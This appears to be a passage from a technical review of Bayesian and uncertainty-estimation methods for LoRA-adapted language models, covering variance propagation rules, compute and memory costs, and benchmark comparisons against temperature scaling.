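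Li and colleagues replace the activation function g by its tangent at the input's mean. For an input with mean μ and variance v, this gives an output mean of g(μ) and variance of g′(μ)²v. The method fails where g curves within the range of the noise. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so for an input with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, the tangent rule gives a mean and variance of zero. But the input is positive 31% of the time, and the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.68. Wieczorek and colleagues use formulas for the output mean and variance that assume a Gaussian input. These are exact for ReLU and GELU and approximate for the sigmoid. The remaining error comes from inputs that are not Gaussian.

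The feed-forward part of a Llama model also multiplies two projections of the same vector entry by entry. The two factors are dependent, and neither paper gives a rule for this product.

Each transformer block uses a residual connection to add its result h(x) to its input x. The usual rule adds the variances of x and h(x) as if the two were independent, although h(x) is computed from x. If x has variance v, the rule gives 1.25v for both h(x) = 0.5x and h(x) = −0.5x, but the correct values are 2.25v and 0.25v. Li and colleagues single out this independence assumption as potentially harmful.

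In an attention layer, each token forms a weighted average of value vectors from other tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of queries and keys, and no simple rule gives their variance because queries and keys depend on the same random inputs. Li and colleagues therefore compute the weights from the means alone and treat them as fixed. If token t has weight aₜ and its value vector has variance vₜ, the variance of the average is Σₜ aₜ²vₜ.

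Fixing the attention weights is a serious drawback for LoRA because it discards all the uncertainty about the query adapters. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* notes that the adapters usually go on the query and value matrices. The rule also assumes that the values at different tokens are independent. If a token attends equally to ten others whose values each have a variance of 1, the rule gives an output variance of 0.1. But the same value adapter produced the noise in all ten, so if their inputs are similar, the correct variance is close to 1.

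Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, also derived a rule that gives the attention weights a variance. They found that using this rule could make variances grow quickly with depth, and in their experiments they kept the attention weights fixed, which is also much faster.

**Normalisation.** LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's D entries and divides by their standard deviation. The denominator depends on the random input, so the operation is not linear. Li and colleagues treat it as linear, which amounts to computing the denominator from the mean activations. Wieczorek and colleagues use the expected squared denominator:

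E[s²(x)] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D) · v̄

Here s²(μ) is the spread of the mean activations and v̄ is the average variance. The formula follows because the expected square of each centred entry is its squared mean plus its variance.

In a test with synthetic activations, s²(μ) was about 1 and v̄ about 2.5, so the expected squared denominator was about 3.5. The new rule closely matched the means and variances from 4,000 samples. By the formulas of Wieczorek and colleagues, the linearised rule underestimates the denominator, which makes the output variance about 3.5 times too large, although they write that the rule underestimates the variance.

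The new rule still treats the denominator as a constant. This is reasonable when thousands of entries vary independently, because their fluctuations average out. Noise from a rank-8 adapter moves many entries together, so the denominator may vary much more between weight samples.

Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the average. Bergna and colleagues include v̄ in the denominator when they scale the variance but not when they scale the mean. This keeps the model's original predictions but uses two different denominators for the same vector.

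Drawing logits for the final softmax from the propagated means and variances takes almost no compute, as in linearised prediction. But if the earlier rules have dropped the correlations, the logits are drawn independently. In the two-option example from the previous section, independent draws gave 73% instead of the correct 87%.

### Why the correlations are too expensive to keep

Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, or about 2.1 million for a 512-token question. At four bytes per entry, storing a covariance matrix for every token would take 34 gigabytes per layer. Including the covariances between tokens would raise that to 17.6 terabytes. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate a 1,000- to 100,000-fold increase in memory for the smaller vision models they use.

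A full posterior covariance also requires more computation. According to Li and colleagues, the number of operations for a linear layer then scales with the square of the number of weights. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, compared with 17 million when all correlations are ignored.

A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds noise in only eight directions per token, so low-rank covariances could be a compromise. But the rank grows with both depth and sequence length, because every adapted layer adds more directions and attention brings in noise from other tokens. Wieczorek and colleagues nevertheless suggest block-structured or low-rank covariances as an extension. Bergna and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that such approximations either still let variances compound or become intractable again.

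### Streamlining: linearise every layer

Streamlining, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the linearised rules throughout. Its means are therefore identical to the activations of the mean network, and only the variances carry information about the posterior. The method then rescales the predictive variance by a single factor fitted on validation data.

Streamlining had an ECE of 1.7% on the image set CIFAR-100, with a Laplace posterior over the attention layers in the last two blocks of a vision transformer. Averaging 50 sampled networks gave 11.4%, and linearising the whole network at once gave 8.1%. Streamlining's advantage probably comes partly from its fitted scale factor, which the other two methods did not have. Wieczorek and colleagues later compared Streamlining with ordinary temperature scaling on a different posterior, giving both the same calibration data, and the ECEs were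 3.0% and 2.8% respectively.

Li and colleagues also tested a decoder, the small language model GPT-2. They fitted a Laplace posterior to the feed-forward layers in its last four blocks and evaluated the model on three tasks with two possible answers each: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), word meanings in context (WiC) and paraphrase detection (MRPC).

| Task | Accuracy: sampling | Whole-network linearisation | Streamlining | NLL: sampling | Whole-network linearisation | Streamlining |
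|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.6 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| WiC | 51.1 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| MRPC | 66.5 | 72.0 | 41.6 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Li and colleagues write that their method systematically outperforms sampling here, but its NLL was higher on two of the three tasks. On WiC and MRPC, its NLL was no better than 0.69, the score from always giving both options 50%. The drop in accuracy to 41.6% on MRPC is surprising because Streamlining leaves the mean logits unchanged. The probit formula that converts logits into probabilities may be the cause, because its generalised form can reverse the order of two options.

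### Calibrated Variance Propagation

Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), the method of Wieczorek and colleagues, makes three changes to Streamlining. It uses the Gaussian formulas for activation functions, uses the expected denominator for normalisation, and multiplies the variance by a fitted scale factor before these operations throughout the network. Because the first two changes make each output's mean depend on its input's variance, CVP's predictions can differ from the mean network's at every layer. Wieczorek and colleagues fit the scale factors by minimising the NLL on held-out data, with all other parameters frozen.

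The focus here is selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Coverage at 0.5% risk is the largest share of questions that a model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while getting at most 0.5% of those answers wrong. Temperature scaling cannot change this score on a two-option task, because it keeps the questions in the same order of confidence. A method improves coverage only if it identifies which answers are more likely to be wrong.

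The table shows results for BEiT-3, a model with about 226 million parameters that processes images and text. The task, NLVR2, is to classify whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. Time is relative to one pass with sampled weights.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 0.9 | 83.4 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 5.9 | 0.41 |
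| With temperature scaling | 0.9 | 83.4 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 82.9 | 10.7 | 19.9 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 83.1 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| Streamlining | 2.1 | 83.4 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| CVP | 2.5 | 83.8 | 14.6 | 23.5 | 1.3 | 0.36 |

Temperature scaling matched CVP on ECE and NLL with almost no computation, so CVP's advantage is in ranking the answers. This advantage is uncertain at 0.5% risk, where coverage has a standard error of 2.6 points for CVP and 2.2 for Streamlining. At 1% risk, the gap between them is about nine points, nearly four times its standard error. CVP and four samples are too close to separate at either level, but CVP took less time. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, the ViLT model's coverage at 0.5% risk was 10.8% with CVP, 2.6% with Streamlining and 10.5% with four samples.

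Across six combinations of model and dataset, CVP took between 2.2 and 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass. On VQAv2, predictions from four samples had a lower calibration error (ECE) than CVP's with both models, even though the sampled predictions had no calibration step.

Wieczorek and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the coverage figures have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

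| Version | Coverage at 0.5% risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CVP | 19.1 | 2.2 |
| With linearised normalisation | 16.3 | 2.1 |
| With linearised activation functions | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| With one scale factor at the output | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Without scale factors | 17.2 | 4.1 |
| Streamlining | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Streamlining with per-layer scale factors | 15.6 | 2.9 |

The normalisation rule contributed most to coverage, though it did not improve the ECE. Adding per-layer scale factors to Streamlining hardly helped, probably because Streamlining's variances never affect the means. The benefit of CVP's scale factors therefore depends on its other two changes.

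An earlier comparison by Li and colleagues appears to conflict with the result for activation functions. On MNIST, they found an ECE of 2.7% with linearised activation functions and 49.8% with moment matching, which also computes the mean and variance under a Gaussian input. A Laplace posterior that is too wide may explain the difference, because the excess variance distorts the means under moment matching but not under linearisation.

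CVP's fitted factor for the logits exceeded 100 for BEiT-3 on NLVR2 and fell below 0.1 for the same model on VQAv2. Because these corrections are so large, the final variance is better understood as a calibrated confidence signal than as an estimate of the variance that the posterior implies.

### How far the results carry over to LoRA

The CVP tests used only image classifiers and encoder-style models that answer questions about images. These models had at most 228 million parameters, and their posteriors came from training the networks' own weights with IVON rather than training LoRA adapters. Wieczorek and colleagues leave text generation and other kinds of posterior to future work.

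The posteriors were also narrow. For CIFAR-100, Wieczorek and colleagues set IVON's effective number of training examples to 5 million, although the dataset has 50,000 training images. For the same curvature, this makes the variances about a hundred times smaller than the true number would. Local approximations are more accurate when variances are small, so the results may not hold for a wider posterior.

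No published work appears to have tested layer-by-layer propagation with a LoRA posterior on a decoder language model. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* provides suitable posteriors for Llama and Qwen models, but its predictions use the mean network or sampled adapters. A direct test would compare the propagated logit variances with those from several thousand sampled adapters on the same questions. It would also show how much variance is lost by holding the attention weights fixed when half of the attention adapters are on query matrices.

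### Uncertainty in the activations instead of the weights

Bergna and colleagues avoid the weight posterior altogether. Their method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), keeps every weight of a finished model fixed and treats the activation function as uncertain. They first run training inputs through the model and store the vectors that enter the activation function φ at a chosen layer. They then place a Gaussian process on the function, with φ itself as the prior mean, and condition it on the values of φ at the stored points. Since these values agree exactly with the prior mean, the posterior mean is still φ and the model's point predictions do not change. The variance at a new vector z is

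v(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + εI)⁻¹k

The kernel k(z, z′) = c² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²) measures similarity, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. The matrix K holds the similarities between stored points, and the vector k holds their similarities to z. With one stored point at distance d and negligible ε, the variance is c²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). It is zero at the stored point, 63% of c² at distance ℓ and 98% at distance 2ℓ. The later layers carry this variance forward using linearised rules like those above.

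Bergna and colleagues set c and ℓ from simple statistics of the data instead of training them. To save computation, they compress the stored vectors into cluster centres and use only the 50 centres nearest to each new vector. For a given set of centres, using fewer of them can only raise the variance.

The formula does not use the training labels, so GAPA measures how far an input lies from the training inputs, which is only one source of epistemic uncertainty. It cannot detect when the labels near a familiar question are too few or too contradictory to determine the answer.

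This makes it well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. With the image classifier ResNet-56, Bergna and colleagues used uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. The AUROC rose from 0.924 for the original model to 0.953 with GAPA. A more elaborate Laplace method reached 0.960 and had a better NLL (0.19 versus 0.23 for GAPA), but it took 364 seconds on the test set, while GAPA took 3.3 seconds.

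Better detection of unfamiliar inputs can come with worse calibration on familiar ones. On MNIST, GAPA raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 0.919 to 0.963, but it also raised the ECE on the digits from 0.5% to 1.6%. Placing GAPA at the fourth of four layers instead of the third raised the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.951 but increased the NLL from 0.07 to 0.12.

Bergna and colleagues also applied GAPA to the decoder Llama 3.2 3B. They stored about 12 million vectors from Wikipedia articles, then used the model's average epistemic uncertainty over a passage to tell Wikipedia text from general web text. With at least about 1,000 cluster centres, GAPA separated the two better than the entropy of the model's predictions did, even at the single temperature that worked best for entropy on the test data. A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance, because its estimated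 curvature was close to zero. The experiment measured whether a passage resembled the stored text and did not test whether the model's predictions were correct.

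## What do these methods cost on large language models?

Fitting a Bayesian adapter usually takes 1% to 25% longer than ordinary LoRA training, but a prediction averaged over ten weight samples takes nearly ten times as long as an ordinary one. The extra memory needed is small for short answers, but large when a method needs gradients to make predictions or when the model writes long texts.

### Extra parameters

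A full covariance matrix for 6 million adapter weights would take 144 terabytes, roughly ten thousand times the 14 or so gigabytes that Llama 2 7B needs at 16 bits per weight. Storing one variance per weight instead takes only 24 megabytes.

BLoB trains about 40% more parameters than ordinary LoRA, and Bayesian-LoRA about 9% more. Laplace-LoRA trains no extra parameters, but in the test that *Bayesian-LoRA* reports, it stores about 5 million values for its curvature factors, slightly more than the adapter contains. ScalaBL adds only about a thousand parameters, regardless of layer width.

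For a single adapter, the standard deviations that BLoB adds seem unlikely to be the memory bottleneck that *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* says they could be. On Qwen2.5 7B they occupy 6.5 megabytes, while the model occupies about 15 gigabytes. ScalaBL's saving matters more to someone who stores many adapters. For 10,000 adapters, BLoB's standard deviations would take up 65 gigabytes and ScalaBL's extra parameters 36 megabytes. Both methods would also need about 150 gigabytes for the matrices A and B.

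### Fitting time and memory

Yang and colleagues timed 10,000 steps of LoRA training on Llama 2 7B with and without the curvature calculation for Laplace-LoRA. The calculation added 2% to 14% to the training time and 1% to 4% to the peak memory. They repeated the calculation ten times during each run, but once at the end is enough, so they expect an overhead of about 1% in practice. The timings look approximate, because the extra time was 641 seconds for both ARC sets and 155 seconds for both Winogrande sets, even though the medium Winogrande set has four times as many questions as the other.

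Shi and colleagues measured fitting times for BLoB and TFB on Llama 3.1 8B, with five passes through each dataset. TFB starts from a trained adapter, so the last two columns include the time for both ordinary LoRA training and TFB's search. All times are in seconds, with a batch size of 4 unless otherwise noted in the heading.

| Task | LoRA | BLoB | TFB search | LoRA + TFB | LoRA + TFB, search at batch size 12 |
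|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 338 | 371 | 1,203 | 1,541 | 784 |
| ARC-Challenge | 632 | 685 | 1,257 | 1,889 | 1,231 |
| ARC-Easy | 1,238 | 1,360 | 1,246 | 2,484 | 1,778 |
| Winogrande, medium | 1,339 | 1,476 | 1,237 | 2,576 | 1,780 |
| OpenBookQA | 2,692 | 3,257 | 1,238 | 3,930 | 3,179 |
| BoolQ | 6,489 | 7,251 | 1,452 | 7,941 | 7,397 |

BLoB took 1.08 to 1.21 times as long as LoRA. The search alone took 3.6 times as long as LoRA training on the small Winogrande set but only 0.22 times as long on BoolQ, because it uses 500 questions and at most five rounds regardless of the training set's size. Each question took about 0.48 seconds per search round, compared with 0.11 seconds in training, which would be consistent with ten forward passes per question in each round.

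Shi and colleagues describe TFB as up to five times faster than BLoB, which holds if the adapter is already trained. When the time to train the adapter is included, BLoB was faster on every task at batch size 4, and at batch size 12 TFB was slightly faster only on OpenBookQA. Shi and colleagues object that such timings leave out the time spent tuning BLoB's settings. This is fair, since one failed training run would take longer than the difference between the two methods on most of these tasks.

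The search needs no gradients, so at the same batch size it used 55% to 80% as much memory as LoRA training. BLoB used up to 11% more memory than LoRA.

*Bayesian-LoRA* compares more methods on the medium Winogrande set. The table gives its figures as multiples of an ordinary LoRA adapter.

| Method | Training time | Peak memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 4 samples | 4 | 1 | 4 |
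| Deep ensemble of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayes by Backprop, 4 samples | 4.19 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Laplace, last layer | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.79 |

Some of these differences probably come from the software or the settings. Dropout should hardly slow training, because each step still needs only one pass, so the dropout runs that took 4 times as long probably used four passes per step. The same may be true of Bayes by Backprop, because its training time should be close to BLoB's with one weight sample per step, which is how Shi and colleagues ran it. The ensemble needs three times the memory only if its members train at the same time with separate copies of the frozen model. Bayesian-LoRA's own overhead of 23% is more informative.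 Most of it comes from the inducing matrices, since the overhead is still 19% without the normalizing flow. With four flow layers it is 38%.

Fitting is quick in absolute terms. Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical training run takes 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), so a deep ensemble of ten would take about one to three hours.

### Prediction time

Shi and colleagues also timed predictions for the roughly 7,200 test questions in the six tasks. The ordinary adapter took 118 seconds and TFB with ten weight samples took 1,114, which is 9.4 times as long, or about 0.14 seconds more per question. BLoB took 33 seconds longer than LoRA to train on the small Winogrande set. At the measured rate, ten-sample prediction would add more time than that after about 240 questions.

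In the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues measured time and peak memory for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using the Winogrande test set with four questions per batch. Across these models, ordinary adapters and temperature scaling, which need one pass, were much faster than the methods that average ten. No sampling method was significantly faster than the others. ScalaBL's small number of random factors does not speed up prediction, because changing an early layer still requires recomputing everything after it. The deep ensemble also needs ten passes, so the Bayesian methods save training time compared with it but no prediction time.

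Nearly all the methods had the same peak memory use as a single ordinary adapter, because the software runs the ten samples one after another and keeps only their probabilities. The exception was Laplace-LoRA, which used far more memory, and its memory use grew quickly with model size. It was also slower than the ordinary adapter, even though it does not sample weights.

### Why does Laplace-LoRA look cheap in one test and expensive in another?

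The two results are compatible because they cover different stages. Yang and colleagues took their measurements during fine-tuning and the curvature calculation, which uses the low-rank KFAC method described earlier. Samplawski and colleagues took theirs during prediction, when Laplace-LoRA linearises the model and needs the gradient of every answer logit with respect to every adapter weight.

An ordinary forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Calculating gradients requires keeping many of them until the backward pass. As a rough guide to the difference, LoRA training, which needs gradients, used 1.2 to 1.8 times as much memory as TFB's search, which doesn't. Training adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch, whereas linearised prediction needs them separately for each question and each logit. With 6 million adapter weights, the four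 gradients for one multiple-choice question take up 96 megabytes. A batch of four questions needs less than 0.4 gigabytes, so storing the gradients probably doesn't explain the extreme memory use. The way the software computes them may matter more.

Storing these gradients becomes a problem when the prior precision λ is chosen on held-out questions, because Yang and colleagues then compute the gradients for the whole validation set in advance. Holding out 20% of OpenBookQA gives 991 questions, whose gradients would fill about 95 gigabytes.

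In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Laplace-LoRA's predictions took 4.36 times as long as one ordinary forward pass on a task with two answers, which is consistent with this account. If that time consists of one forward pass and two backward passes, each backward pass takes about 1.7 times as long as a forward pass, and a question with four answers would take nearly eight times as long as an ordinary prediction. One backward pass is avoidable because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a question with four answers needs only three.

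Computing the exact covariance of all the logits is impractical for a full vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 possible tokens, so this would take about 32,000 backward passes for every token of output. A faster alternative is to draw a random weight change δ from the posterior and compute the product Jδ directly. One forward sweep gives the linearised change in all the logits at once and takes about as much compute as two or three ordinary passes. But each draw needs its own sweep, so linearisation loses its main advantage over sampling, which is that thousands of draws take almost no compute.

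### What long outputs add

A multiple-choice answer needs one output token, but a written answer may need thousands, which the model produces one at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the software stores two vectors, the key and the value, for every earlier token in every layer. Attention uses these vectors to include information from earlier tokens.

Each weight sample needs its own key-value cache. LoRA usually changes the query and value matrices, so different samples compute different values in the first layer. Their inputs to later layers then differ, which changes the keys there too. In a 32-layer model, the samples can share only the first layer's keys, which make up 1/64 of the cache.

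In Llama 2 7B, the keys and values consist of 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers per token, which take up about half a megabyte at 16 bits. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 2.1 gigabytes, and ten weight samples need 21 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Llama 3.1 8B shares keys and values between attention heads and needs a quarter as much per token. But it accepts texts of up to about 131,000 tokens, and at that length one sample would need 17 gigabytes and ten would need 172.

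Running the samples one after another, as the benchmark does, no longer avoids storing vectors for all ten samples at once. Every sample has to process the same text up to the current token before their probabilities can be averaged to choose the next one. If the software discarded the stored vectors, each sample would have to reprocess the text for every new token. For an output of 1,000 tokens, that is about 500,000 token computations per sample instead of 1,000.

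It is faster and takes less memory to generate the whole text with the mean weights and then score it with each weight sample in turn. Each sample can process all the tokens in parallel, and only one key-value cache has to exist at a time. The samples then measure uncertainty about the text but do not affect what the model generates.

An engineer can merge the posterior mean into the frozen weights, as with an ordinary adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* offers this as a deterministic mode and draws samples only when a user needs calibrated confidence. Merging ten weight samples would require ten copies of the adapted matrices, or a new merge before each pass. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, computing the adapter product BA takes as many multiplications as applying A and B separately to 2,048 tokens, so keeping them separate takes less computation for short inputs. Using only the merged mean loses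 the further calibration gain from averaging over samples.

### Ways to save, and what they give up

Using five samples instead of ten halves the time and raises the sampling error by 41%. Shi and colleagues varied the number of samples from 0 to 160 on the small Winogrande set. Calibration and NLL generally improved with more samples, but Shi and colleagues describe the difference between ten samples and a very large number as mild. BLoB's lower accuracy with five samples suggests that going below ten is riskier.

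Randomizing only the last layer saves far more time, because all the weight samples can share the computation of the earlier layers. With TFB's noise in the last layer only, ten samples took 182 seconds instead of 1,114, and a hundred took 924. Each additional sample took about 8 seconds, or 7% of the time for an ordinary run. The output matrix holds about 6.5% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so the software was probably recomputing that whole layer for each sample.

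Sampling takes even less computation when only the last layer's A is random. The noise then enters through eight numbers, and the logits are exactly Gaussian, with a covariance given by the formula for a single LoRA layer. The combined task has seven possible answers, so a program could compute one 7 by 7 covariance matrix per question and take thousands of draws in almost no time. A last-layer posterior also needs only one store of keys and values, which helps with long outputs. But it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers, and the good results of last-layer TFB come from an experiment with a large training set, which left little overconfidence to correct.

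A GPU can process several weight samples at once. Software for serving LoRA models can already handle a batch in which each request uses a different adapter and all of them share the frozen weights, so it can run ten weight samples the same way it runs ten users' adapters. Each sample of 6 million adapter weights takes up 12 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

How much time batching the samples saves depends on what limits the GPU. When the GPU generates one token at a time for one user, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it reads them only once for a batch of ten samples. For Llama 2 7B with 4,096 tokens of text, one sample requires reading about 16 gigabytes per token, including the stored keys and values, and ten samples require about 35. Ten samples would therefore take a little over twice as long as one. The saving is much smaller for a long question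 with a one-token answer, because arithmetic then limits the GPU, and ten samples need ten times as much. The saving also largely disappears on a busy server, where the nine extra samples take batch slots that other users' requests could have filled.

Bayesian-LoRA's four samples took only 2.79 times as long as one ordinary pass, possibly because of batching. Going from two samples to four added 0.64 of a pass's time per sample. At that rate, ten samples would take about 6.6 times as long as one pass.

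Using the same ten stored samples for every question is simpler than drawing new ones each time, but an unlucky draw then affects every answer in the same way, as it would in an ensemble of ten. Drawing new samples for each question lets the sampling errors largely cancel over many questions.

**Propagating variances in one pass** took two to three times as long as one sampled pass in the small models described earlier. If attention weights are computed from the means alone, a model generating text would have to cache a variance for each value but not for each key, so the cache would grow by half instead of tenfold. However, this would lose correlations and all uncertainty in the query adapters.

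**Distillation** does the averaging in advance. An engineer runs the ten-sample model on a large set of unlabelled questions, records its averaged probabilities p̄, and trains a new adapter to reproduce them by minimising −Σᵢ p̄ᵢ log qᵢ, where q is the new adapter's prediction. That adapter needs one pass per question, and the engineer can merge it into the frozen weights. Recording the probabilities for 10,000 questions takes 100,000 passes. Each later prediction saves nine, so the savings match the passes used for recording after about 11,000 predictions, not counting the new adapter's training.

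The distilled adapter does not show how much the samples disagreed unless it is also trained to predict that disagreement. Its confidence may also be unreliable on questions unlike those in the unlabelled set, because distillation does not train it on such questions. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* does not include a distilled method, so its comparisons do not show how much calibration would remain after distillation.

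## Are the resulting uncertainties better than those of simpler methods?

Bayesian adapters are much better calibrated than ordinary adapters that have overfitted a small training set. Their advantage over temperature scaling, which fits only one number, is far smaller. A posterior is therefore useful mainly when labels are scarce, questions differ from the training data, or a single probability is not enough.

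### The original comparison

Most tests of Bayesian adapters follow the design Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers fine-tune a model with 7 or 8 billion weights on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, then compare accuracy, ECE and NLL on test questions. The main results for Laplace-LoRA come from training on all the training questions, which leaves none for fitting a temperature. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of these questions and used the other 20% to choose either a temperature or Laplace-LoRA's prior precision λ. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with ECE in percent.

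| Task | ECE: ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | NLL: ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
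| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every task except ARC-Challenge, and a slightly lower NLL on all six. But averaged over the tasks, temperature scaling achieved 88% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in ECE and 97% of its reduction in NLL. So most of what the posterior corrected was general overconfidence, which can also be corrected by adjusting a single temperature. When Wang and colleagues introduced BLoB a year later, they compared it with dropout, ensembles and Laplace-LoRA, but not with temperature scaling.

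### A benchmark with more to learn

Samplawski and colleagues argue that the usual tasks are a poor test of Bayesian adapters because fine-tuning barely changes accuracy on several of them. In their benchmark, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (June 2026), Qwen3 8B answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% afterwards (another table gives 91.2% afterwards). Accuracy also barely changed on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. If an adapter learns almost nothing new, a posterior over its weights can do little except recalibrate the base model's existing answers.

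The benchmark keeps the older tasks and adds five:

- **Circuit Logic** asks for the output of a logic circuit drawn in text characters. Fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy.
- **SLAKE** has yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 89.2%.
- **SymbolicRegressionQA** shows the graph of a function and asks which of four equations produced it. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%.
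- **MathVerse** has mathematics problems that depend on a diagram. Accuracy hardly moved, from 50.2% to 51.3%.
- **MMStar** has questions about images that a model cannot answer from the text alone.

The comparison covers ordinary adapters, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB, with four training runs of each method. Four of the benchmark's five developers also worked on ScalaBL, so they are not neutral about it. The developers took each method's settings from its original code and did not retune them for each model.

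### Temperature scaling from 0.6 to 14 billion weights

Samplawski and colleagues use OpenBookQA to show how competitive temperature scaling is. The table gives the NLL for five Qwen3 models, labeled by size in billions of weights.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE adapter | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| MLE with temperature scaling | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
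| Ensemble of ten | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| BLoB | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| ScalaBL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| TFB | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

On the four larger models, temperature scaling and BLoB give the same results to two decimal places. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot distinguish a complex Bayesian method from a simple baseline.

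Their results on the two ARC tasks favour BLoB more. BLoB had a lower NLL than temperature scaling with each of the four smaller models, but a higher NLL with the 14B model. With the 0.6B model on ARC-Challenge, BLoB had an NLL of 0.90 and an accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 1.06 and 60.1% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, but BLoB's noisy training can prevent some of the errors caused by overfitting.

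TFB, applied to ordinary adapters, had a higher NLL than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of these three tasks and five models.

### Does the advantage last as the training set grows?

Samplawski and colleagues tested how the results depend on the amount of data by training Qwen3 8B on four Winogrande sets, each containing the smaller ones, and using the same test questions throughout. The table gives the NLL.

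| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE adapter | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| MLE with temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The Bayesian methods' large advantage over the MLE adapter disappears with 10,234 training questions, but the number of passes through the data also changed. Every adapter trained for 5,000 steps of four questions, which is 125 passes through the smallest set and two through the largest. Some of the MLE adapter's overconfidence on the small sets therefore comes from repetition, and shorter training would reduce it without extra computation. TFB's high NLL on the small sets probably has a related cause, since TFB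 can add little noise to an overfitted adapter before exceeding its loss tolerance.

Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL with the two smallest training sets, but it used an unrealistically large set of 30,164 labelled held-out questions, 188 times the size of the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labelled questions would train on them, since 10,234 training questions were enough to bring the NLL down to 0.36.

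The held-out questions also appear to match the test questions poorly. With the largest training set, temperature scaling raised the NLL at all five model sizes, for example from 0.70 to 0.75 with the 0.6B model. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a temperature fitted well on 30,164 questions similar to the test questions should have done at least about as well as no scaling. If the held-out questions were easier than the test questions, the fitted temperature would have been too low. The Winogrande results may therefore understate how well temperature scaling works when the held-out and test questions are well matched.

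The ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's predicted probability and its correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then averages this sum over questions. Unlike NLL, it limits the penalty for one confident error. With 640 training questions, BLoB had a worse NLL than temperature scaling but a better Brier score (0.341 compared with 0.366).

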